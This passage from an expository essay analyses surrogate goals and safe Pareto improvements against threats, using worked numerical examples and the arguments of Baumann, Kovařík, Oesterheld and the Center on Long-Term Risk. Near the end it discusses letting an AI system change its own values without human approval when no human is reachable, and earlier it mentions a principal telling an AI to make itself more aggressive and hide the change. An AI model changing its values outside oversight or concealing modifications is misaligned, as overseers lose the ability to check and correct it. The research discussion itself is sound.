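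The comparison changes if the target expects many threats, because threateners will eventually realize if he is only pretending to have a surrogate goal. If they return to their original threats after three refusals, pretending saves the target 240 in total. A real surrogate goal could save him up to 1,200 over 20 threats. A display costing 250 would then be worthwhile only if the surrogate goal were real.

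### Paying the threatener for her doubt

If some doubt remains, the target can choose a surrogate that would cost the threatener less to violate. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the surrogate is real, and that a pretender would always refuse. She then expects the target to give in to a surrogate threat with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If carrying out this threat costs her c, her expected gain is

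0.36 × 50 − 0.64 × c.

The original threat is worth 14 to her, so she prefers the surrogate only if c is at most 6.25, compared with 10 for the original. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's terms, the cost ratio between the original and the surrogate threat must be at least 10 / 6.25 = 1.6 to compensate for her doubt.

| Her probability that the surrogate is real | Chance that she expects him to give in | Highest acceptable cost of the surrogate threat | Cost ratio needed |
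|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 8.06 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.94 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0 | No ratio is high enough |

The target doesn't have to pay for this compensation directly. If the surrogate is real, he gives in as often as before and still expects to lose 20. The threatener saves on carrying out threats, so with a cost of 6.25 her true expected gain rises from 14 to 16.25. The target could still suffer if this higher gain led people to threaten him more often.

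This method can only compensate for a limited amount of doubt, because the threatener can't save more than she would have lost by carrying out the original threat. If she thinks the probability that the surrogate is real is below 0.7, she prefers the original threat even if she would lose nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat. The limit is stricter when she demands more. If she demanded 100 and he still gave in 40% of the time, a probability of 0.9 would require a cost ratio of 3.2. If she demanded 150 at the same probability, she would be indifferent between the two threats even if carrying out the surrogate threat lost her nothing. This is a serious weakness, because extortion works best when the threatener stands to gain much more than she would lose by carrying out the threat, and in those cases a small doubt makes her prefer the original threat.

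A target could instead give in to surrogate threats more often. At a probability of 0.9, he would have to give in 0.4 / 0.9 = 44% of the time, whatever the demand. His expected loss would rise from 20 to about 22, still far below 80. But he would concede more often than before, and a surrogate goal was supposed to leave the bargain unchanged.

### When only the threatener knows her costs

A threatener who is certain that the surrogate is real may still prefer the original threat. Baumann gives the example of a punch, which can knock the victim unconscious and stop him from fighting back. A tap on the chest can't do this, however much the victim minds it, and he would struggle to convince anyone that he would act as if it had knocked him out.

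The surrogate threat may also cost her more than the target realises. Suppose carrying it out would cost her 15, while the original would still cost her 10. If the target gives in to surrogate threats with probability q, she prefers them only if

50q − 15(1 − q) > 14,

which means that q must be above about 0.446, rather than 0.4. If the target doesn't know which threateners have this higher cost, he has to offer all of them the higher rate. This is worth doing if half of them have it. At a rate of 0.4, half would make surrogate threats and half would make original ones, for an average loss of 50 per threat. At a rate just above 0.446, all of them would choose the surrogate and the average loss would be about 22.

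But suppose the surrogate would cost some threateners 60. He would have to give in about 67% of the time to attract them, and would lose about 34 per threat. If fewer than 23% of threateners were in this group, he would do better to keep giving in 40% of the time and let that group threaten the original goal. These figures assume that the number of threats stays the same.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, analyses this trade-off. His model starts with a single goal. The target can give in, which transfers an amount R to the threatener, or refuse. If he refuses, she can carry out the threat, which costs him T, or drop it, which leaves both with 0. If both knew that she would lose by carrying it out, she would drop it and he would always refuse. Baumann therefore lets her payoff from carrying out the threat be θ, which only she knows. It could be positive, for instance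 because she gains a reputation. She carries out the threat if θ is at least 0, so the target gives in if

R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T.

With R = 50 and T = 100, he gives in if he thinks she is more likely than not to follow through, as in the running example.

Baumann then adds a surrogate goal that she fully believes in. Carrying out the threat now gives her θ_O if she threatened the original goal and θ_S if she threatened the surrogate, so she threatens the surrogate when θ_S > θ_O. If p is the probability that she carries out the threat, the surrogate improves the target's expected payoff by

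p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

In the running example, p × T is 60, so if three quarters of threateners preferred the surrogate, it would save the target 45 per threat on average.

The drawback is that a threatener who would lose less by carrying out her threat is in a stronger bargaining position. Baumann measures this with the Nash bargaining solution. He assumes that if the parties fail to agree, the target gets −αT and the threatener −αC, where C is her cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, is how credible the threat is. The payment that maximises the product of their gains is

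R = α(T − C)/2.

If T is 100 and the threat is fully credible, she receives 45 when C is 10 and 47 when C is 6. A surrogate that she prefers therefore costs the target an extra α(θ_S − θ_O)/2, and one that she doesn't prefer costs him nothing extra. His expected bargaining loss is

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)]/2.

Baumann accepts that other assumptions about a failure to agree are possible, but he is mainly interested in how the loss changes as the surrogate becomes more attractive.

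For an example, he assumes that θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average of θ_O is 0 and the average of θ_S is μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate cheaper to threaten. The chance that she prefers the surrogate is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. His formulas give these values:

| μ | Chance that she threatens the surrogate | E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] |
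|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.01 |

Raising μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26% of threats. Raising it from 2 to 3 deflects only another 6%, and it strengthens the threatener's bargaining position more than the first increase does. Baumann concludes that the target can't have both a high chance of deflecting threats and an arbitrarily small bargaining loss. If the target knew exactly how hard it was for the threatener to threaten each goal, he would only need to make the surrogate very slightly easier to threaten.

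When executed threats do a lot of harm, the surrogate's benefit to the target easily outweighs his loss of bargaining position. Suppose the original threat costs threateners 10 on average, the costs of the original and surrogate threats each have a standard deviation of 2, and α is 1. If the surrogate also costs 10 on average, it saves the target 30 per threat and weakens his bargaining position by about 0.6. If it costs 6 on average, it saves him about 55 and weakens his position by about 2.

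Baumann adds that for some values of T, p and α, no surrogate may be worth adopting, however attractive it is to threateners. With his normal distributions, this can't happen if adopting a surrogate takes no effort or resources. A surrogate that almost everyone found hard to threaten would attract only the few threateners who found it slightly easier to threaten than the original goal, and they would gain very little bargaining power. But it would deflect so few threats that even a small amount of effort or resources spent adopting it could outweigh the benefit.

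### When she can't tell how well the threat will work

The threatener may also be unsure how vulnerable each goal is. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, combines several factors into a single measure of vulnerability, including how much the target cares about the goal, what carrying out the threat would cost and whether third parties would punish it. The threatener's estimates are X_O for the original goal and X_S for the surrogate. If B(x) is the benefit to her of threatening a goal with vulnerability x, she threatens the surrogate only if

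E[B(X_S)] > E[B(X_O)].

Both sides know how uncertain her estimates are, so this isn't a problem of private information.

If B is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter. B is a straight line in the running example if vulnerability is the chance that the target gives in, because the threatener's expected gain is 60 times that chance, minus 10. She would then prefer a surrogate with a slightly higher average chance, however unsure she was about it. But if a failed threat would be disastrous for her and an especially successful one only a little better than usual, she may avoid the surrogate even if it is more vulnerable on average. Baumann notes that if there is any chance that the surrogate is less vulnerable than the original, some possible B would make her prefer the original.

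He works through cases in which vulnerability has a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if it is the product of many independent factors. The logarithms of X_O and X_S then have normal distributions with means μ_O and μ_S and standard deviations σ_O and σ_S. If B(x) = x^a for some positive a, she threatens the surrogate when

μ_S + aσ_S²/2 > μ_O + aσ_O²/2.

If B(x) = 1 − 1/x, which makes a vulnerability close to zero very bad for her, the condition is

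μ_S − σ_S²/2 > μ_O − σ_O²/2.

The table applies these conditions to the case where she knows the original's vulnerability exactly. It shows how vulnerable the surrogate must be on average, as a multiple of the original's vulnerability. When σ_S is 1, the surrogate's true vulnerability has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of her median estimate.

| Threatener's benefit | σ_S = 0.5 | σ_S = 1 | σ_S = 1.5 |
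|---|---|---|---|
| B(x) = x² | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| B(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B(x) = √x | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| B(x) = 1 − 1/x | 1.28 | 2.72 | 9.49 |

In the top row, uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive, because the threatener gains a lot if it turns out to be very vulnerable. In the bottom row, if the threatener understands the surrogate poorly, the target may have to make it more than nine times as vulnerable as the original. Inspection that reduced σ_S from 1.5 to 0.5 would lower this to 1.28 times.

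Baumann thinks a target can probably influence μ_S more easily than σ_S, because σ_S depends on what the threatener knows. If so, the target may have to accept a large loss of bargaining power. But Baumann doesn't know whether real threateners have benefits or estimates like those in the bottom row, and his model leaves out how much the extra vulnerability would hurt the target.

### If she threatens the original goal anyway

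A threatener may think a target's surrogate goal is a trick even when it is real. Baumann considers the worry that the target's new goals would then make him respond badly to her death threat. He replies that the new goals still include the old ones, so the target responds as he always did. The surrogate doesn't help the target, but it doesn't leave him worse off either. In the running example, he expects to lose 80 with or without it, plus anything he spent on making it believable.

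The reply doesn't hold if the target has made himself less likely to give in to original threats to steer threateners towards the surrogate. Suppose he now gives in to original threats 30% of the time instead of 40%. The original threat is then worth only 8 to a threatener who knows this. If she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the surrogate is real, a surrogate threat is worth 11.6 to her, so she chooses it even though it has the same execution cost of 10. But when a threatener ignores the surrogate and makes the original threat, he now loses an average of 85 instead of 80. Since he loses an extra 5 to each threatener who does this and saves 60 on each one who switches to the surrogate, the lower rate benefits him unless those who ignore the surrogate outnumber those who switch by more than 12 to 1.

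## Whether a surrogate invites more or larger threats

Most of the calculations so far assume that people make as many threats as before and demand as much. A surrogate goal might change both. The worry has four steps:

- Carrying out a threat against the surrogate does no real harm.
- Because of this, the threatener or the target behaves differently.
- Threats therefore become more frequent or larger, or targets refuse them more often.
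- The extra threats and refusals cost the target more than the surrogate saves him.

A surrogate is supposed to be harmless, but that alone doesn't give the threatener a reason to behave differently. In the running example, she cares about the target's loss of 100 only because it makes him more likely to give in, and the surrogate is meant to leave that likelihood unchanged. She has reason to make more threats only if the surrogate also changes something she cares about, such as her costs, legal risk or conscience.

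The target has a more direct reason to change his behavior, because he is the one who would have suffered the harm. He may bargain harder if he has less to fear from refusing.

The last step requires a large increase in threats. If the target gives in as often as before, he loses 20 per threat instead of 80, so he is worse off only if the number of threats more than quadruples.

### Friendly, neutral and hostile surrogates

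Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threatening the target more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes it less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it makes no difference.

In the table below, the target still gives in to original threats 40% of the time, but his response to surrogate threats varies. The threatener loses 10 by carrying out either kind of threat.

| Chance that he gives in to a surrogate threat | Value of that threat to her | Threat she makes | His loss per threat | Rise in threats that would cancel his saving |
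|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | Original | 80 | He saves nothing |
| 0.4 | 14 | Either | 20 if she picks the surrogate | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 20 | Surrogate | 25 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.8 | 38 | Surrogate | 40 | 2-fold |

If the target gives in to only 10% of surrogate threats, the threatener returns to the original threat, which is still worth 14 to her. An unattractive surrogate therefore doesn't discourage threats. To discourage them, the target would have to give in less often to both kinds. If he gave in to both 25% of the time, her best threat would be worth only 5.

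Baumann warns that, like a policy of never giving in, such a change might provoke punishment aimed at the original goal. In this example, the threatener would lose 9 per threat, or 180 if she expected to threaten him 20 times. If she instead punished him once, she would lose 10 and he would lose 100. Baumann doesn't consider this argument decisive.

A friendly surrogate has the opposite problem, because it rewards extortion. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate to be as close to neutral as possible.

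### How many more threats would it take?

Suppose the target gives in to surrogate threats half the time, and a second threatener must spend 16 on preparations before she can threaten him. The original threat is worth 14 to her before preparation costs, so she previously left him alone. A surrogate threat is worth 20, so she now makes one. The target faces two threats instead of one, but his total loss falls from 80 to 50.

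He would be worse off only if threats rose more than 3.2-fold. For each person who already threatened him, there would have to be more than 2.2 others whose preparation costs lay between 14 and 20. The experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues don't show whether so many people are close to making a threat, because each test scenario begins with a threat already made. Their proposal to measure how much other agents can extract would help if those agents could also decide whether to make a threat.

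The comparison also leaves out what threateners do with their gains. When threats have risen 3.2-fold, the target loses as much in total as before, but the loss now consists entirely of concessions, so threateners collect 80 from him instead of 20. If they use the money to threaten others, the surrogate may protect its owner but harm other people.

The legality of the surrogate act could make a much larger difference. Baumann points out that threatening to create a platinum sphere may be more attractive than threatening murder simply because death threats are illegal. Suppose ten people could threaten the target, but fear of prosecution deters nine of them. He expects to lose 80 to the remaining one. If threatening to make a sphere is legal and all ten do it, he expects to lose 200, even though he is no more likely to give in to each threat. Under these assumptions, a surrogate is worst for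 people the law already protects well.

The target can reduce this problem by taking the threatener's legal risk into account. If a death threat carries an expected penalty of 15, he could respond to a surrogate threat only if the threatener first gives up something worth 15 to her. The surrogate threat would then be worth −1 to her, like the death threat. A law against extorting money by any kind of threat would have a similar effect if it punished both threats equally.

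### Larger demands and larger spheres

A threatener who already threatens the target might demand more in response to a surrogate. In its account of concession equivalence, the Center on Long-Term Risk allows for a very small increase in demands, proportional to how much less the threatener loses by carrying out the surrogate threat.

To illustrate how small it could be, suppose the target gives in to a demand of D with probability (110 − D)/150. As in the running example, he then gives in to a demand of 50 with probability 0.4, and 50 is the threatener's best demand if carrying out the threat costs her 10. If it costs her c, her best demand is 55 − c/2.

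| Cost of carrying out the surrogate threat | Her best demand | Chance that he gives in | Her expected gain | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40% | 14 | 20 |
| 9.9 | 50.05 | 40% | 14.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 38% | 17 | 20.1 |
| 0 | 55 | 37% | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Even a free surrogate threat barely increases the target's loss, because he refuses larger demands more often. But it raises the threatener's gain by 44%, which could attract new threateners. Under this response rule, the main danger of such a surrogate is more threats rather than larger demands.

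The threatened act could also become larger. If the target minds bigger spheres more, without limit, as Baumann proposes, the threatener may be able to apply more pressure than before. The harm she can threaten by killing him is limited, but with enough platinum she could threaten to make a sphere that he minds ten times as much as death.

A concession-equivalent policy offers some protection, because the target responds to a surrogate threat as he would to a matching original threat. If no such original threat is possible, the policy gives him no reason to concede. An agent that actually cares about ever larger spheres lacks this protection, unless its designers limit how much it minds them to the harm threateners could otherwise have done.

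### Neutrality in changing circumstances

A neutral surrogate may not stay neutral. Baumann notes that better mining technology could make platinum spheres easy to produce, while demand for platinum elsewhere could make them harder to produce. If the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat in the running example fell from 10 to 2, the threat would be worth 18.8 instead of 14. If the loss rose to 30, the threat would be worth only 2, and the threatener would go back to threatening the target's life.

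Baumann suggests replacing a single surrogate with a rule that picks one for each set of circumstances. The rule would aim to make the surrogate easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does. Burning money partly achieves this. If Alice can do the same damage to Bob's business with $50 of advertisements instead of $100, the matching surrogate threat is to burn $50. But burning money doesn't expose Alice to the legal risk or the reputational damage of the original threat.

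Threats are also more burdensome for some threateners than for others, and Baumann's model of private information implies that the target can't make one surrogate neutral for all of them while reliably deflecting their threats. He hopes that the idea will still work despite small errors, or that future AI systems will work out the details. He also thinks threateners might conceivably explain to their targets how best to adopt a surrogate, if the targets make it slightly favorable to threateners in return. The threateners would gain too, since a surrogate can be less burdensome for them to threaten.

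### When protection makes the target bargain harder

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take more risks when they are protected against losses. A driver with full insurance, for example, may park less carefully. Similarly, a target who expects a surrogate to deflect threats expects that refusing will do him no harm by his original values. He therefore has a reason to make himself harder to pressure before any threat arrives. He might train his delegate to concede less often, or choose a more stubborn one.

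Suppose he reduces his chance of giving in from 0.4 to 0.2 for both kinds of threat. His expected loss from a surrogate threat falls from 20 to 10, and the value of the threat to the threatener falls from 14 to 2. The surrogate is neutral in itself, but having it has led him to make a change that hurts the threatener. If she overlooks the surrogate or doesn't believe in it, his expected loss from an original threat rises from 80 to 90.

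With a two-sided safe Pareto improvement (SPI), such as an agreement to replace war with a less harmful contest, both sides have this incentive. An SPI improves the outcome for any given set of demands, but the parties may demand more because they expect its protection. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects a party to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

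An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. The Center describes these as working definitions. In its example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

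### Demanding 60 instead of 50

Adding numbers to the Center's example helps show why the difference matters. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have to divide a territory worth 100. Each commits to a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to more than 100, the countries go to war and each ends up with −50.

Aliceland thinks there is an 80% chance that Bobbesia will demand 40 and a 20% chance that it will demand 50. If Aliceland demands 50, it is sure to get 50. If it demands 60, its average payoff is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38, so it demands 50.

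Now suppose the countries can agree to replace war with a mock conflict that leaves each of them with 20. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to join this agreement, a demand of 60 is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so Aliceland demands 60. The table shows the results if Bobbesia in fact demands 50.

| Situation | Aliceland's demand | Bobbesia's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement is possible | 50 | 50 |
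| Aliceland expects Bobbesia to join, and it joins | 60 | 20 |
| Aliceland expects Bobbesia to join, but it declines | 60 | −50 |
| Aliceland knows in advance that Bobbesia will decline | 50 | 50 |

Once Aliceland has committed to 60, Bobbesia does better by joining, because it gets 20 instead of −50. The argument for participation independence is that joining therefore leaves Bobbesia's bargaining position no worse than declining would. But Bobbesia would have had 50 if the agreement had never been possible. Although the mock conflict is a safe improvement for any fixed pair of demands, its availability changes what Aliceland demands, which leaves Bobbesia 30 worse off.

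Participation independence can be easy to achieve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes renegotiation programs, which bargain as they would by default. If bargaining fails and both sides' programs propose the same less damaging outcome, they accept it instead. If the other side doesn't take part, the program follows its default. When the parties choose their programs independently, neither can choose a tougher default in response to the other's actual participation. But each can still choose a tougher default because it expects the other to participate, so these programs don't guarantee foreknowledge independence.

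The Center is less sure of the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence, though it says some researchers consider the requirement important. One advantage is that trying to introduce an SPI can't backfire by changing an AI system's demands. In the example, if Aliceland wrongly expects Bobbesia to join, a real war follows that would not have happened if nobody had thought of the agreement. If Aliceland kept its demand at 50, a failed attempt would do no harm.

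Surrogate goals raise the same issue, since a target could give in to both kinds of threat 20% of the time instead of 40% and still be concession-equivalent. Foreknowledge independence would require him to keep the 40% rate he would have chosen if he had expected only original threats. An agent that adopts its surrogate goal before setting its bargaining policy has a reason to keep that rate, and the Center wants to find out which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to such an agent.

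### Kovařík's objection

The Center relates foreknowledge independence to an objection by the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, who considers the usual framing of SPIs unrealistic. He argues that the principals and their delegates must behave outside the game as if nobody had ever invented SPIs. In his view, it isn't enough for players to treat games with the same structure the same way, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld still assume in their work on token games.

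He illustrates this with a fairy who appears after the principals have sent out their delegates and can no longer influence them. She offers a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. The principals can safely sign because nobody expected her and prepared differently. In reality, people would know about SPIs in advance and could adapt to them.

Some of this adaptation could be deliberate, as when a principal tells an AI system to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the change. Other principals might gradually come to favour aggressive delegates without realising why. Even if nobody intends to change anything, principals with aggressive delegates may do better than others, which would make aggressive delegates more common.

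Kovařík's main example is a merchant whose caravans have to pass through a forest full of bandits. By default, armed bandits demand part of the goods and the caravans give in. The merchant then commits his caravans to treat unarmed bandits exactly as they treat armed ones. The hope is that bandits will leave their weapons at home and nobody will get hurt. These are the merchant's payoffs for each journey:

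| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3 | 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2 | 9 |

The merchant does best if his caravans give in when all the bandits are armed and resist when none are. If a share ε of the bandits is still armed, resisting is worth 9 − 11ε on average and giving in 4 − ε, so resisting is better whenever fewer than half are armed. The merchant can tell his caravans to resist everyone without breaking his commitment, because they still treat armed and unarmed bandits alike.

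The consequences depend on what the bandits can do. If they would rather become farmers than face resistance, they leave the forest and the merchant is better off. But suppose they are rangers who charge the caravans for keeping the forest free of monsters. Originally, the merchant and the rangers each get a payoff of 3. If the caravans stop paying, the rangers leave and the forest becomes too dangerous to cross. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1.

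Bandits who expect the caravans to resist, and who can visibly commit first, do better to keep their weapons. If the merchant and the bandits each believe they committed first, the caravan resists armed bandits and people get hurt. Repeated encounters might prevent this, because the bandits could threaten to bring back their weapons if caravans began to resist.

Kovařík's example therefore gives little support to the fear that harmless threats will multiply. The greater danger is that targets will refuse more often, and that threateners who expect this will keep threatening what the targets really value. He suggests that the parties could compensate whoever loses from the arrangement, or commit to leaving their policies unchanged for a certain period. He concludes only that SPIs will fail in more settings than one might expect.

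### The replies

Oesterheld replied that he, Conitzer and Baumann already knew that behaviour outside the game had to stay the same, though he acknowledged that his paper with Conitzer says little about it. He disagreed that this requirement is so unrealistic. If an agent changes its goals immediately, the new goals will guide all its later decisions. In an isolated dispute, there may be few other decisions to distort. And if a principal leaves everything to a delegate, only the delegate has to behave as it would have without the SPI.

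He gives the example of two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them. The clients sign a contract that pays each lawyer according to the payoffs of the modified game, in which a harmless clash counts as if it were a damaging one. The lawyers may know that their clients don't really mind the clash, but they still have a financial reason to avoid it. Even if a client begged his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would have good reason to ignore him.

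A client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the contract. Oesterheld thinks many clients would use their regular lawyer, and that it is hard to tell in advance how aggressive a lawyer will be. Kovařík suspects people are better at judging this than they realise, though he agrees that the problem is probably smaller for unusual, one-off disputes.

Oesterheld also accepts that the objection applies to some important cases. In a remark that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he imagines giving an AI system control of his resources in 20 years. He says it would be a problem if knowing that he would use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions before then, including how to train the system.

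Another reply to Kovařík was that the merchant should make a stronger commitment. He should work out how often his caravans would resist if all bandits were armed, and keep to that rate even when the bandits are unarmed. This is close to foreknowledge independence. Bandits should leave their weapons behind only for merchants who make this commitment, and a merchant could build a reputation for keeping it. Kovařík agreed that this would work but didn't see how people could make such a commitment. Once unarmed robbery is common, a world in which all bandits are armed may be so different that nobody can say what the merchant would have done in it. He thought the commitment was more realistic for a very powerful AI system.

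Both sides largely agree about the mechanism and differ mainly over how often it will matter. The objection seems strongest for institutions that use many AI delegates over a long period and adjust them according to results. If a company judges its negotiating system only by the company's real losses, refusing surrogate threats won't hurt the system's score, and training may make it refuse more often even if nobody intends this. A partial remedy, suggested by the lawyers' contract, is to score the system during training as if every executed surrogate threat had done the damage of the original. The company would also have to use this scoring when choosing between versions of the system. Otherwise it could bring back the incentive by picking the version that refuses most often.

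## Better than the default is not yet the best choice

Kovařík objects that knowing about a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) might change how the parties bargain. Even if it doesn't, the proofs show only that an SPI is at least as good as the default. Oesterheld raised this problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, he asks why agents would use an SPI on their default strategies when some third strategy might be better than both.

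In the running example, one such strategy is for the target to commit never to give in, without adopting a surrogate goal. If the threatener believes him and gives up, he loses nothing. If she makes the original threat anyway and carries it out, he loses 100. If g is the probability that she gives up, he loses 100 × (1 − g) on average.

| Chance that she gives up (g) | Loss by default | Loss with a surrogate | Loss if he never gives in |
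|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

Refusal beats the surrogate only if g is above 0.8. A target who estimates g at 0.9 therefore has a reason to refuse, even though the surrogate beats the default. He has to estimate g to choose between refusing and adopting the surrogate. SPIs were meant to spare the parties such estimates, and they do when the alternative is the default, but not when it is a commitment to refuse.

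### The missing step

The argument for adopting an SPI can be written out as follows:

1. However the parties would have bargained by default, the SPI leaves each of them at least as well off.
2. So each party does at least as well with the SPI as with the default.
3. **Missing step:** no party has to give up a better option in order to adopt the SPI.
4. So it is rational for each party to adopt the SPI.

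Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorems establish the first line for particular games, and the second follows from it. The third needs a separate argument.

The Center on Long-Term Risk restates the gap using a rule f that turns each default strategy p into an improved version f(p). If P is the set of strategies the SPI covers, f(p) is at least as good as p for every p in P, but it may be worse than a strategy q outside P. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, P contains the ways delegates might play the original game when their principals leave them free to play it, so it excludes a principal's binding order never to give in.

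P includes the possibility that a delegate decides to refuse every threat without any such order. But the guarantee compares each strategy only with its own improved version. A delegate who always refuses does at least as well with a surrogate as without one. A delegate who has a surrogate and gives in 40% of the time could still do worse than one who has no surrogate and always refuses.

In the Demand Game, too, the SPI may not be a country's best choice even though it improves on the default. If both commissions would have played the random equilibrium, the SPI gives each country an expected payoff of 1. Aliceland might instead commit its army to invade and make sure Bobbesia knows. It then gets 2 if Bobbesia backs down and −3 if there is a war, so it does better than under the SPI if the probability of Bobbesia backing down is above 0.8.

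Oesterheld and Conitzer's result on program equilibrium shows that Aliceland can't gain by submitting a different program if Bobbesia has submitted the one for the SPI. But Aliceland would prefer another equilibrium, in which it always invades and Bobbesia always defends, so the result doesn't establish that the SPI is Aliceland's best choice.

### Splitting the decision in two

One solution Oesterheld discusses is "decision factorization", dividing one large decision into separate parts. In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he says that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding about other commitments.

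The target then decides whether to adopt the surrogate and later whether to commit to refusing, so he no longer has to choose between the two. The table shows his losses, measured by his original values, assuming that the threatener believes in the surrogate and aims at it.

| What happens later | Loss without a surrogate | Loss with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| He gives in 40% of the time | 80 | 20 |
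| He never gives in, and she gives up | 0 | 0 |
| He never gives in, and she carries out the threat | 100 | 0 |

The surrogate is at least as good in every row, so he can adopt it without estimating g. He still has to estimate g when he decides whether to refuse, but he would have to do that without the surrogate too. The missing step is that adopting the surrogate doesn't stop him from refusing later.

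A commitment to refuse can't replace the surrogate as the first decision. Without a surrogate, the commitment reduces his loss from 80 to 0 if she gives up but raises it to 100 if she doesn't, so he has to estimate g to judge it. He therefore has a reason to start with the surrogate, and that reason doesn't depend on how he describes his options.

### Why the order matters

The same table shows why he would be tempted to bargain harder. If he made both decisions together by his original values, he would adopt the surrogate and refuse every threat. If the threatener foresaw this, she would have no reason to aim at the surrogate, and if he refused an original threat and she carried it out, he would lose 100.

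Adopting the surrogate goal first removes the temptation, because by the time he considers refusing, he minds the sphere as much as death. Under his new values, U′, the loss is 100 × (1 − g) if he refuses and 80 if he keeps giving in 40% of the time, so he commits to refusing only if g is above 0.2. He would have used the same threshold without the surrogate goal, so it doesn't make him more willing to refuse, and the threatener has no reason to avoid it.

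| Chance that she gives up (g) | His policy with no surrogate | His policy if he adopts the surrogate first | His policy if he decides first, expecting a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gives in 40% of the time | Gives in 40% of the time | Never gives in |
| 0.5 | Never gives in | Never gives in | Never gives in |

The last column shows the problem with the other order. At g = 0.1, a target who expects to adopt a surrogate soon will commit to refusing, a commitment he would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

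So the harm comes from what he expects when he commits, and the order matters because it affects that expectation. If he had committed to refusing before anyone thought of surrogate goals, he would have counted an executed threat as a loss of 100. He could then add a surrogate later without it having influenced his commitment. Among people who already know the idea, it's hard to show that an earlier commitment took no account of it, but a target who adopts the surrogate before committing doesn't have to show this.

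Baumann recommends this order because the surrogate would absorb any punishment for later refusals, but that protection could tempt a target to refuse more. It is safe for the threatener only if the target minds the punishment as much as he would have minded the original harm.

### Whether the split can be defended

The split is natural when the agent doesn't yet know how it will bargain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's formal account, agents start out uncertain about everyone's strategies, including their own. They may not know how their delegates will choose between equilibria, or what they will prefer after more thought. Such an agent can take the improvement that helps in every case and leave the harder question for later.

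It is also natural when different people make the two decisions. A principal who gives its delegate a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to the delegate has no second decision to make. But that principal could have ordered the delegate never to give in, so it still needs a reason to let the delegate decide whether to give in.

The split is harder to defend for an agent that has thought everything through and can choose a complete plan at once, because such an agent can compare all the combinations directly. At g = 0.1, the split leads the target to give in 40% of the time and lose 20. If the threatener would aim at the surrogate whatever the target did, the target could refuse every time and lose nothing, so following the split would not be the best plan by his original values.

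The target has a reason to follow the split only if the threatener would respond to his departing from it. For example, she might inspect his plan and make the original threat if she found that the surrogate had made him more stubborn. If she can't tell whether his plan follows the split, she also has little reason to trust the surrogate. The split doesn't help in that case, because a surrogate she doesn't trust won't redirect her threats.

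A further assumption is that adopting the surrogate doesn't weaken later commitments. Suppose that if the target simply refused, the threatener would give up with probability 0.9, and the target would lose 10 on average. If she thinks the surrogate is a trick, ignores it and also doubts his refusal, the probability that she gives up might fall to 0.7. He would then lose 30 on average, so he would have done better to refuse without adopting the surrogate.

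Making the decisions in order also takes time, which the threatener may use to bind herself. If g was 0.9 when the target started and is 0.1 by the time the surrogate is in place, he will go on giving in 40% of the time and lose 20, whereas he would have lost 10 on average by refusing immediately. A target who has time for only one commitment must choose between the surrogate and refusal, so he still needs an estimate of g.

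### Earlier commitments that rule out a surrogate

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if surrogate goals work only when they come before other bargaining commitments, timing becomes a priority. It worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out an SPI later. Even if an SPI remains possible, the parties might adopt it only after a conflict has started.

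A rule unrelated to bargaining could have the same effect. In the Center's example, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, and the surviving system can't adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. The Center suggests an exception that would let the system adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it can't reach any human.

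The Center thinks such an exception would add very little risk that the system ends up with the wrong goals. That depends on how well the system can recognise a surrogate goal when nobody can check its judgement. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the system a surrogate goal before deployment, but would have to choose it without knowing what threats the system will face.

The Center also warns that efforts to keep the option of SPIs open might delay commitments that would support them for too long. For example, an agreement to replace war with something less harmful is itself a commitment.

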